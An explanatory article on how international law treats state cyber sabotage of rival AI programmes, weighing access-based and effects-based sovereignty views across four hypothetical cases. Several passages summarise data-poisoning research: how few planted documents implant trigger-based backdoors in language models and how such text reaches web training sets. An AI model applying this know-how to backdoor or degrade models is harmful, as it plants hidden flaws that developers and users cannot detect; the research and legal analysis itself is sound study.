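# International law and norms on cyber sabotage of rival AI programmes

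## How an AI programme can be sabotaged, and which rules might apply

Cyber sabotage of an AI programme means deliberately disrupting, degrading or destroying a rival's AI development through its computers, its data or the people who run them. States have used similar methods against other strategic technologies. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

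No treaty deals specifically with the sabotage of AI, so lawyers argue about how far older, more general rules apply. Some hold that those rules already forbid it, and others that they allow operations that are careful enough. Some strategists think sabotage is justified when the targeted project is dangerous, while other writers want states to promise each other to refrain. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that the word "sabotage" doesn't specify: whether anyone broke into anything, what stopped working and for how long, and who was behind it.

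### The parts of an AI programme

Developers build a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) by training it on text, images and other data. A training run takes weeks or months of computation, during which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. These numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of data, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns how to follow instructions and when to refuse, using smaller and more carefully chosen datasets.

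An AI programme runs on compute, meaning chips, data centres and power, in large quantities and at fixed sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* estimates that Project Rainier, an Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts. The chips need constant cooling as well as electricity. A training run of that size also needs engineers who know how to keep it going, and they are scarce.

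*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as inputs that one state can build up and another can degrade. Its qualitative model maps causes but does not measure their effects. In the model, the inputs take different lengths of time to replace, and a programme stalls if it lacks any one of them. A state with plenty of chips gains nothing from them if it cannot power or cool them. The harm from an attack therefore depends more on whether it hits an existing bottleneck than on how much equipment it breaks.

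Disruption can delay an AI programme or spoil the model it produces. Damage to chips, power or cooling causes delay, and the developer notices at once. The same is true of deleted work, but developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they have little to recompute if a good copy survives elsewhere. Losing key staff also slows a programme, though less abruptly. Tampering with data, software or weights can be worse, because training may finish on schedule and produce a model that is weaker than it should be or has a hidden flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes such tampering harder to detect. A developer with a disappointing model may never learn of the sabotage.

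### What poisoned data can do

Data poisoning, the planting of corrupted material in training data, is the only form of AI sabotage that outside researchers have been able to test directly. In earlier work, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

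Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that the number of corrupted documents needed barely changed with model size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the weights), and varied the number of corrupted documents in the training data. At every size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents but not with 100. Training on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

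The planted documents only taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, and it otherwise behaved normally. The team did not test whether the flaw would outlast realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the effects of planted pretraining data can survive later training on clean data, in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

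A saboteur may instead want to make the rival's model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general loss of quality and found that it grows with the share of the data that is corrupt, following a power law. They used larger shares than the trigger studies did. The figure of 250 documents is therefore good evidence that an outsider could put a hidden flaw into a rival's model, but poor evidence that an outsider could ruin a training run with a few hundred web pages.

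Planted text also has to get into the training set, and most text on the web does not. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that about 0.13 per cent of the pages in a large web archive could carry an outsider's text through collection and filtering. That is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to the training collection they examined. In their experiments, the influence of the planted text shrank after later training, and more so in larger models, which is somewhat reassuring for frontier developers.

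Nobody has publicly documented a state doing this to make a rival's AI fail. The closest documented case involves propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traced material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Their presence in the archive does not prove that any model learned from them. The researchers got one older Meta model to reproduce an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but they could reproduce nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

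*LLMs grooming or data voids* offers evidence on the other side. Its audit put known Kremlin claims to four popular chatbots in April 2025, and five per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim. References to Pravda sites clustered on obscure subjects with little reliable coverage, which the auditors took as a sign of gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation. The audit was small and tested chatbots connected to web search, so it cannot show what had entered their training data. The Pravda network aims to influence what models tell their users, but a state could use the same channel to degrade a model. The first test case below is based on that possibility.

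### Sabotage, espionage and export controls

Copying a developer's research plans or model weights is spying or theft, but the developer still has the weights and can continue training. An intruder commits sabotage by changing, breaking or deleting something.

Hendrycks and colleagues, however, put stolen weights on the same rung of their sample escalation ladder as covert attacks that degrade training. This makes strategic sense, since theft can wipe out a lead as surely as delay can, but it groups two acts that may fall under different legal rules. No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and states have spied on each other for centuries without settling whether customary international law forbids it. Breaking another country's equipment is much easier to bring under an existing prohibition.

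Espionage and sabotage often both begin with gaining access to a system. A security team that finds an unknown intruder on a training cluster cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read files or to corrupt them. A government that assumes the worst may respond to spying as though it were sabotage.

Export controls also slow a rival down, and may do so for longer than most cyber operations could. A government that stops its companies from selling advanced chips abroad acts openly, on its own territory and over its own exporters. Unless it has agreed otherwise by treaty, it is generally free to decide what it sells and to whom. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such controls separately from sabotage, under nonproliferation, as a way to keep AI chips from terrorists and rogue states. Because a state may often cause the same delay by lawful means, delaying a rival's programme does not itself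 make sabotage unlawful. If sabotage is unlawful, it must be because of how the saboteur causes the delay or what else the operation damages.

### Four test cases

In each of the four hypothetical cases below, two states are at peace, a private company is training a frontier model on the territory of one, and the other is suspected of sabotage.

In case 1, the rival state plants corrupted data on public websites that the developer is known to collect from. The developer's own software fetches the data and adds it to a training set of billions of documents. The resulting model has a flaw that the developer finds months later, if at all. The case involves harm without intrusion, because the state never enters the developer's systems and posts only on its own sites or on pages where outsiders may post.

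In case 2, an employee recruited by the rival secretly weakens a training run. The employee has a valid pass and permission to use the systems, so there is no break-in in the ordinary sense. The run finishes, but the model is mediocre, and managers blame the research plan. It is hard to say whether a trusted person's misuse of access counts as a foreign state's entry into the country's systems, and whether the employee's conduct counts as the state's conduct.

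In case 3, an intruder working from abroad deletes saved work and stops training for six weeks. The chips and building remain intact, and the company eventually gets back to where it was, but it has lost time and a good deal of money. If a six-week stoppage counts as damage, many more cyber operations are unlawful than if damage means that equipment has to be replaced.

In case 4, an intrusion disables cooling or power at the data centre, destroying chips and cutting electricity to a nearby town. The operation now harms people with no connection to AI, and it uses code to cause damage that a state could otherwise cause with explosives. Clancy and Naugle report that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, in an attack that caused regional outages and in which debris from a downed drone damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. A drone strike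 is clearly a use of force. Case 4 tests whether the legal answer changes when software causes similar damage.

The facts do not specify how much the victim can prove about who was responsible. We left this open because, even if an operation clearly breaks a rule, the rule may be of little use to a victim who cannot show whose operation it was.

### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature, so its rules come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which binds states generally. The most important treaty for sabotage is the Charter of the United Nations, which contains rules on force and self-defence. Cybercrime treaties matter less than their name suggests. They require governments to make hacking a crime under domestic law so that hackers can be prosecuted, but other rules govern the responsibility of a state that sent the hacker.

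Custom is harder to identify because nobody enacts it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, derives two requirements from those words in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018): a practice must be general among states, and states must accept it as law. Lawyers call the second requirement *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the conduct. It distinguishes legal rules from habits such as greeting heads of state with ceremony, which is common everywhere but not thought to be legally required.

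Secret operations are hard to assess under this test because the practice is partly hidden and the legal beliefs behind it are mostly unstated. States seldom admit to cyber sabotage, and a state that denies an act does not explain why it thought the act lawful. Victims often condemn an operation as reckless or malicious without naming the rule it broke. This helps explain why competent lawyers can look at the same incidents and disagree about what custom forbids. Court judgments and expert manuals help to identify a rule, but a manual cannot make one.

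Voluntary norms are standards of behaviour that states endorse politically without making them binding. The United Nations has produced a well-known set for cyberspace. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation, and other states may respond with unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. Ignoring the norm is not in itself a legal wrong, so the state owes no reparation on that ground. Over time, if enough states follow a norm and come to regard it as obligatory, it may become customary international law.

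*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out a common test for whether a state has violated a binding rule. The International Law Commission drafted the Articles, and the General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept most of them as customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Any claim that a state unlawfully sabotaged an AI programme must establish both elements.

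The list does not include damage. Whether a claimant must show damage depends on the particular obligation, so the six lost weeks in case 3 may be decisive under one rule and irrelevant under another. Attribution covers two separate tasks. Factual attribution means finding out which people, machines or agency carried out an operation. Legal attribution means determining whether their conduct counts as the state's own under the law, and it can fail even when the facts are certain, for instance if the employee in case 2 turns out to have acted from private conviction.

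Article 2 also covers omissions. A state has a duty of due diligence not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm the rights of other states, and it may breach this duty without launching an operation itself.

The prohibitions that might apply to an operation differ in gravity, and the mildest acts of rivalry, such as export controls, normally violate none of them. The least serious violation is a breach of sovereignty. On the access-based view, a state commits one whenever it enters systems on another's territory without authority. On the effects-based view, it does so only if the entry causes damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. The rule of non-intervention is next, and forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide freely. The use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits, is more serious, and a cyber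 operation may qualify if its effects are like those of a physical weapon. An armed attack is the gravest violation, and Article 51 permits the victim to respond with force in self-defence. A victim of a lesser wrong may still take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's wrong.

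## The view that sabotage already breaches sovereignty

A breach of sovereignty is the easiest of a saboteur's possible wrongs for a victim to establish. On the access-based view, an intruder working for another state breaks the law by entering the victim's systems, even before interfering with a training run.

This view holds only if sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can break, rather than just the principle behind other rules such as non-intervention. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is such a rule, and the United States has avoided committing itself. The African Union and most Western states do accept it. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* says the rule was also accepted by all the experts who wrote Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The states that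 accept the rule disagree about what breaks it.

### Entry as the breach

Outside cyberspace, a state can breach another's sovereignty without damaging anything, for example by flying a military aircraft across its border without permission. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters without consent, and the finding did not depend on any damage. Supporters of the access-based view think a server should have the same protection as those waters.

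The African Union states this view most plainly. In its Common African Position of January 2024, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, it affirms that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computing infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, whether or not it causes harm. This is partly for a policy reason: states differ enormously in technical ability, so a harm threshold would mostly benefit those that can work inside foreign networks without causing visible damage. The Union borrows a phrase from *Corfu Channel* to warn that such rules would "be reserved for the most powerful States".

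Lawyers usually attribute the same view to France, although its text is inconsistent. In the summary of *Droit international appliqué aux opérations dans le cyberespace* (2019), the French Ministry of the Armies writes that any unauthorised state penetration of French systems, or any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, *may* breach sovereignty. In the body of the document, it writes that any cyberattack on French systems, or any such effect, *is* a breach. The ministry defines a cyberattack as a deliberate and hostile act through cyberspace, meant to damage the availability, integrity or confidentiality of information or of the systems that process it.

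That definition seems to cover spying, since reading a secret file damages its confidentiality. But the ministry states in a footnote that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself. In *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, Roguski (2019) noticed this tension and was disappointed that France had left it unresolved. The footnote is less of a problem for sabotage than for theft, because an intruder who corrupts a training run has done much more than read files. It still matters in the weeks before the intruder acts, when the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage.

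Austria's position starts from damage but comes close to the access-based view. In its 2024 paper (in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)*), Austria accepts that physical damage certainly breaches sovereignty and that a temporary loss of function in critical infrastructure may do so. It says espionage may also be a breach, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations". This matters for AI because private companies do most frontier training. Austria gives the example of a state that hacks another's foreign ministry to read its files. When the ministry discovers this, it has to shut down its systems and use a substitute while it cleans them. Austria regards the operation as a breach. A developer that found an unknown intruder on its training cluster might have to respond in much the same way as the ministry.

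Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* points out that Austria gives no reason why breaking into a chip maker to steal its designs should be a breach while other break-ins are not. The commentary finds a further hint of Austria's view in its position on "logic bombs", code that lies dormant in a system until something triggers it. Austria maintains that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting them abroad as a precaution. An act needs justifying only if it would otherwise be unlawful, so Austria presumably thinks that planting them breaks a rule, most likely sovereignty. A state that wanted to be able to sabotage a rival's training at short notice would probably need a similar foothold in advance.

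### Harm as the breach

In its 2022 position, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Sovereignty*, Canada rejects the comparison with aircraft and warships, arguing that a remote operation with effects in another country is not physical presence there. Roguski sets out the opposite argument, that a state that penetrates a foreign computer exercises its power on foreign territory, which the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled out in the *Lotus* case (1927). Both arguments are reasonable, and no international court has chosen between them.

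If entry alone is not enough, the operation has to meet one of the effects-based view's three tests, which Tallinn Manual 2.0 sets out as physical damage or injury, loss of functionality, and interference with (or takeover of) an inherently governmental function such as running elections, collecting tax or defending the country. The Manual's experts agreed that physical damage, injury and a relatively permanent loss of function were enough, but could not agree on lesser effects, on operations that affect only data, or on whether planting malware is enough by itself. The governmental-functions test does not require damage. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, it depends on whether the operation interfered with data or services that the function requires. Sabotage of a model that a company was training for the armed forces might therefore meet this test, but sabotage of an ordinary commercial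 model would not.

In its 2021 paper, Germany "essentially concurs" with the Manual on physical damage, but notes that citing the Manual does not necessarily mean endorsing it. Germany thinks some substantial software failures may also breach sovereignty, but excludes negligible effects. It treats harm to a company of special public interest as a sign of a breach, but not as sufficient to establish one.

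Japan holds a similar middle position, according to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026). Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, connects this position to Japan's active cyberdefence framework, which authorises "remote access and neutralization measures". If every unauthorised entry breached sovereignty, Japan would need a legal excuse each time it used these measures on a computer abroad. Canada also wants room to act against hostile hackers, provided the effects are negligible. The best practical argument for the effects-based view is that a state that has to defend its networks may need to enter someone else's.

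### Why AI training is awkward for an effects test

Kurosaki argues that the effects-based view fails to protect AI training, because the worst damage to a model may not look like harm when it happens.

A model that learns a hidden flaw from poisoned data suffers no physical damage. Kurosaki accepts that a defender of the effects-based view would say the model lost functionality when it was poisoned. But nobody can demonstrate that loss until something triggers the flaw, perhaps months or years later, and standard safety training may fail to remove the flaw or may even hide it. The governmental-functions test is no easier to meet, because the victim would have to trace a long causal path from the planted data to an eventual public failure. The law would therefore protect victims mainly after the harm had come to light.

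Stolen weights raise a different difficulty, since the developer's own copy still works as before. The developer has lost control of the stolen copy and cannot recall it, and the thief can remove its safeguards. Kurosaki compares this with the theft of more than 21 million people's background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015. A thief who takes model weights gains an American capability itself, rather than information about American capability as in the earlier theft. He also notes that the United States once imposed export controls on advanced model weights. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, but had by then put on record that the spread of weights affected its national security.

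Kurosaki is right that theft fails all three tests, but so does most ordinary spying. Interface's *Cyber Red Flags* records that the Tallinn experts agreed that custom does not prohibit espionage as such, and France holds the same view despite its strict position on penetration. A state that calls the theft of model weights a breach of sovereignty is asking others to abandon their long-standing tolerance of espionage.

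His argument about poisoning confuses a gap in the law with a difficulty of proof. If a poisoned model is impaired, the saboteur may have breached the effects-based rule as soon as the impairment occurs, even if nobody discovers it. A stealthy intrusion can go undiscovered for just as long. The access-based view does have an advantage once an investigation begins, because investigators may find a record of the intruder's login, which is much easier to prove than the difference between the existing model and the one that would otherwise have existed.

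### The four test cases

The two views lead to the same conclusion in case 4, in which an intruder disables cooling or power, destroys chips and blacks out a nearby town, because there was both unauthorised entry and physical damage. Germany's paper covers both the broken equipment and the harm that results. Austria goes further and classes a hack that damages a power station and causes a blackout of several hours as an unlawful use of force.

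The access-based and effects-based views can give different answers in case 3, where an intruder deletes saved work and stops training for six weeks. On the access-based view, the intruder breached sovereignty by getting in. On the effects-based view, the answer depends on which state's position is applied. The chips still work, but the developer lost data and time, and the Tallinn experts could not agree on whether losses of this kind are enough. Canada thinks that an operation which only forces the victim to reboot or reinstall an operating system is probably not a violation, and it looks for significant harm comparable to that caused by physical damage. However, it also considers economic disruption, and losing six weeks on a very expensive training run might be serious enough. Germany might regard the incident as a substantial software failure. The Czech Republic's 2020 position counts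 disruption of infrastructure that significantly affects national security or the economy. A government that has told its public how much depends on AI would find it fairly easy to argue that this test is met.

In case 2, a recruited employee with a valid pass secretly weakens the run. The African Union's rule concerns unauthorised access *by a state*. The company authorised the employee to do its work, but it never gave the rival state permission to use its systems through that person. If the employee's conduct counts as the state's own, the access-based view can cover the case fairly easily. The Czech Republic treats any cyber operation by another state's organ physically present on its territory as a breach, without mentioning effects. That would cover an undercover intelligence officer whom the company had hired, but probably not a local engineer who took a bribe. The effects-based view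 is harder to apply, because the run finished and the victim state would struggle to prove that anything had lost its function.

Case 1 is the hardest for the access-based view, because the rival posts its corrupted text in public and never enters the developer's systems. Kurosaki recommends the access-based view partly because it protects "at the moment of intrusion", and poisoning is one of his two main examples. Yet his evidence that poisoning is practical concerns web-scale datasets. Researchers showed that an attacker could have poisoned portions of some of them for as little as $60. Such an attack is much closer to case 1 than to a break-in. The rule he favours does not cover a saboteur who leaves corrupted data in public for the developer to fetch, although it does cover one who enters the developer's storage and edits the data there.

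A poisoned web page differs from a malicious email attachment, although a supporter could reply that the attachment also needs the victim's help, because someone has to open it, and that nobody would call the resulting access authorised. The attachment runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine, whereas the page is text that the developer's software reads like any other text. If reading it amounted to foreign access, so would reading the pro-Kremlin websites that have turned up in a public web archive, and it would be difficult to say which foreign web pages did not breach sovereignty.

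The answer would change if the rival hacked other people's websites to plant the text. The African Union's rule would then apply, primarily to protect the state where those sites are hosted. The Union adds that an operation against one state's infrastructure may also breach another state's sovereignty if it impairs functionality there, so the developer's state might have a claim too. None of this applies if the rival uses only its own sites and open forums.

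France's wording fits case 1 better because it covers effects on French territory as well as penetration. A flawed model on French servers is arguably an effect that the rival deliberately produced by digital means. The Just Security assessment of the French paper found it unclear which effects France means, and gave the example of an operation that only slows a system down. A saboteur could also argue that the developer's own decision to collect the page caused the flaw. Relying on effects is still the most promising way to call case 1 a breach of sovereignty, but the victim would have to prove a hidden impairment, which is the difficulty that Kurosaki thought the access-based view would avoid.

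### Whether custom is moving towards the access-based view

Kurosaki writes that customary law "appears to be moving toward pure sovereignty", his name for the access-based view. The best evidence for this is the African Union's text, which sets out the position of its 55 member states. The African Union reports that its Peace and Security Council adopted the position in January 2024 and that its Assembly then endorsed it. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that, as a result, it has become very difficult to sustain the older view that espionage leaves sovereignty intact if it causes no harm.

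Several other states lean the same way. Iran has argued that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems abroad may breach sovereignty, and Costa Rica has argued that espionage sometimes does. Brazil argued in 2021 that intercepting another state's telecommunications already violates sovereignty, and that states have not shown enough practice or legal belief to create a new customary rule permitting violations by computer. This may be the best legal argument for the view, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want a harm threshold.

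The access-based view has less support outside Africa. A version of the Cyber Law Toolkit's survey that predates the African Union's text lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as expressly endorsing the Tallinn approach, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as following it to some extent. It lists only France and Iran as proposing a test based on entry. Digital Watch's summary of UN talks counted over 30 countries and two regional groups with published positions, so many governments have yet to explain their views individually. Sander (2019) found that states stay silent about different kinds of cyber operation for different reasons, so their silence cannot safely be read as agreement with either side. Kurosaki himself accepts that a majority vote does not decide custom, and that the practice and beliefs of specially affected states matter. Some of the states with the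 most capable cyber forces have not accepted the access-based view.

Newer statements have not settled the threshold. According to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions in 2025, and Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to state activities in cyberspace, which is compatible with either view of the threshold. At the UN's new Global Mechanism on cyber security, which held its first plenary meeting in July 2026, governments still have to work out in detail how the law applies. The NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn began work on a third edition of its Manual in 2021, but Kurosaki, writing in July 2026, still treats the 2017 edition as the standard statement of the effects-based view.

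The access-based view fits state practice badly, since many states break into foreign networks to spy. France has an offensive cyber doctrine which, according to War on the Rocks, allows its forces to alter the availability or confidentiality of data on an adversary's systems, in accordance with international law. This need not contradict France's legal position, because the law allows some operations in war or in response to another state's wrongful act. But it shows that France wants a strict rule protecting its own networks while keeping the option to operate against foreign ones.

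Kurosaki answers the problem of state practice with an argument from the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment (1986). A breach does not by itself weaken a customary rule, but a state's claim that it was entitled to act as it did would. A government that denies having hacked anyone makes no such claim, so on this argument the rule survives however often states break it in secret.

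In its 2021 position, China lists "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks among possible violations of sovereignty, though the sentence also mentions disruption and damage and can be read as requiring them. A July 2026 announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds respect for "digital sovereignty", and a spokesman said countries have the right to choose their own path of AI development. A Chinese complaint about sabotaged training could rely on either statement. Meanwhile, US officials suspected China of the 2015 personnel-records theft, which China has denied. More recently, *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Articles of War, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report that an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage against technology companies and government agencies.

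Russia's Information Security Doctrine commits the country to protecting its "information sovereignty", and Russia has proposed a convention on international information security at the UN. British and American authorities attribute the SolarWinds intrusion to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, but Russia has denied this.

The *Nicaragua* argument explains why these denials do not refute the access-based view, but it gives that view little support, because a bare denial is no evidence of what the state thinks the law is. The argument is also stronger for a rule that most states usually obey than for one that their intelligence services may break every week. Victims also do not always treat an intrusion as a legal wrong. A former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft of the American personnel records "honorable espionage work".

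Kurosaki expects AI to change these attitudes, because states that once wanted freedom to spy now have training data and model weights to protect. He points to Pax Silica, a US-led declaration whose 24 signatories commit to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". This is a good reason to think that governments may come to want the access-based rule, but it isn't yet evidence that they believe it binds them. Kurosaki does not claim that the United States has accepted it.

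Some states also do claim a right. Canada openly maintains that neither espionage nor remote operations with negligible effects breach sovereignty, while New Zealand and the United States have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. By Kurosaki's own reading of *Nicaragua*, such open claims count against a customary rule in a way that secret hacking does not. Canada's claim would cover an intruder who looked around a training cluster and left, but not one who destroyed the chips in case 4. Whether it would cover the six lost weeks in case 3 is open to argument.

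## The view that the law leaves room for careful sabotage

Canada claims a limited freedom to act inside foreign networks. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, go further in *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), arguing that cyber sabotage could lawfully hold back China's AI research if the saboteur designed the operation carefully enough.

Proponents of this view look for a rule that forbids a sabotage operation, and where they find none, they conclude that a state may go ahead. They do not argue that China has done anything to deserve sabotage.

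### Corn and Jensen's argument

The chapter focuses on data. China gathers it on a huge scale, which Corn and Jensen regard as one of its advantages in AI. An outsider can corrupt data without breaking any equipment. They summarise their reasoning in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the US military academy.

Proponents of this view compare sabotage with espionage. International law has no rule that makes either wrongful as such, so a lawyer has to ask whether a particular operation breaks some other rule. They add that states have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany blew up war supplies in New York harbour. In the early 1980s, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that reportedly led to a pipeline disaster.

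International law has no rule against sabotage as such, but this gives the view only modest support. It has no rule against arson as such either, yet a state that burned down a foreign data centre would clearly break the law. The history of sabotage supports the view even less, because secret operations are poor evidence of what states think the law allows, and the 1916 bombing happened before the UN Charter prohibited the use of force.

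Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, as are most cyber operations that merely disrupt a system. They find non-intervention a harder question. That rule covers only coercion over matters a state may decide freely (its *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain). On their account, corrupting data is not coercive in itself, and whether the data is public or private makes little difference. Coercion depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be unlawful.

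They also rule out two possible justifications for sabotage. China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack or a use of force against the United States, so the United States could not sabotage it in self-defence. In most cases the research is not a prohibited intervention either, so the sabotage could not be a countermeasure. The rest of their argument therefore matters more, because an operation that did break a rule would have few justifications left.

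They caution that each case needs its own analysis, which depends among other things on where the data came from and how much it currently matters to AI development. There is little or no state practice on coercive cyber interventions to guide it. They write that they are "not advocating for such actions", only arguing that international law would not rule them out.

The caveat about careful design may be the hardest to satisfy. An operation against a dataset inside one laboratory might affect only that laboratory, but corrupted text on the public web could reach anyone who trains on the same archives as the target, including developers in the saboteur's own country.

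There is also a legal gap. In their summary, Corn and Jensen treat force and intervention as the main limits, and write that an operation clear of both "would not otherwise be barred by international law". The African Union would say that an intruder had already breached sovereignty by getting in. Corn had answered this objection some years earlier, while he was a lawyer at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, when he and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, denied that sovereignty is a rule of its own. Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, called it overly simplistic to treat every prejudicial act on another state's territory as a breach. The permissive view depends on their being right about sovereignty, and the best official support for their position comes from Britain.

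### The British and American positions on sovereignty

In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018), Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system. But he was "not persuaded" that sovereignty creates a specific rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention, and he said the British government held that no such rule currently existed.

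The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) says that any prohibition on state conduct must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty that binds the states concerned, and that the general concept of sovereignty is too unclear to create one. Britain therefore expects anyone who asserts a rule to prove that it exists, whereas Brazil puts the burden of proof on those who want an exception for computers.

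A later Attorney General, Suella Braverman, repeated the position in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She added that states can agree that an operation is unlawful even if their legal reasons differ. She also wanted to preserve room for the legitimate activity that crosses borders online every second. Both speeches describe Britain's own offensive cyber capability, which a rule against unauthorised entry would restrict.

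The United States has been less definite. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (2020) that his department did not see enough widespread and consistent state practice to establish a customary ban on cyber operations that fall short of force and intervention. He also told his lawyers to "tread carefully" where even a few states had publicly called a type of operation a prohibited intervention. Ney thanks Corn, among others, for help with the published version, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, so the Pentagon's position and Corn's scholarship are not independent of each other, though that is no reason to think either is wrong.

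The formal American statement to the UN a year later is more guarded. In the extracts quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the United States of America (2021)*, the government maintains that remote operations on computers abroad are not unlawful in themselves, most clearly when their effects are trivial or absent. But it adds that an operation that is neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention could still violate international law "in certain circumstances", without explaining which circumstances or which rule.

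This makes it harder to cite the United States in support of sabotage. An operation that spoils a training run is meant to have a significant effect, so it is not among the operations that the government was most confident were lawful. Corn and Jensen go further than their own government has in public.

Later statements have not closed the gap. Caroline Krass, who held Ney's old post in 2023, repeated in that year's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* that states must take each other's sovereignty into account. She did not explain what follows if they fail to, and spent most of the international-law part of the speech on intervention and countermeasures. In July 2026 Kurosaki still treated the 2021 American text and the 2022 British speech as the two governments' positions. He adds that the United States has since opposed creating a separate group on international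 law within the UN's Global Mechanism, where it might have had to state its position more clearly.

### What counts as coercion

If sovereignty is not a rule, non-intervention must be the main legal limit on operations below the level of force. The International Court of Justice gave the standard account in its *Nicaragua* judgment (1986), which found coercion to be "the very essence" of a prohibited intervention. The Court listed matters a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system and its foreign policy. It did not define coercion, beyond noting that it is particularly obvious when force is involved.

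On the narrow reading, coercion means making a state do something or stopping it from doing something. Estonia takes roughly this view in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Estonia (2021)*. The typical case would be a threat with a demand, such as an operation that shuts down a country's banks until its government drops a policy.

Quiet sabotage of AI does not look much like that. The saboteur in case 2 makes no demand, and the victim's government may never learn that anything happened, so it has nothing to give in to. This is probably the best argument for treating careful sabotage as lawful.

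Braverman proposed a wider reading, under which an intervention is unlawful if it coercively deprives a state of "its freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely. She thought this could happen even when nobody can identify a particular act that the state was forced to take or prevented from taking. A state whose AI programme keeps failing because of foreign interference has arguably lost control in this sense. Corn and Jensen's phrase about depriving China of a protected prerogative fits this wider reading, so they do not rely on the narrow one alone.

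Krass did not choose between the narrower and wider readings of coercion, a concept she called "undertheorized and underdeveloped". She thought the test was most clearly met when a state had in fact been compelled to act or refrain from acting. But she rejected the idea that coercion always requires force, because non-intervention would then add nothing to the ban on force. Lawfare's *A Frontier Without Direction* criticised Braverman's speech, which set out Britain's wider reading, for missing an opportunity to clarify what non-intervention means for offensive operations in peacetime.

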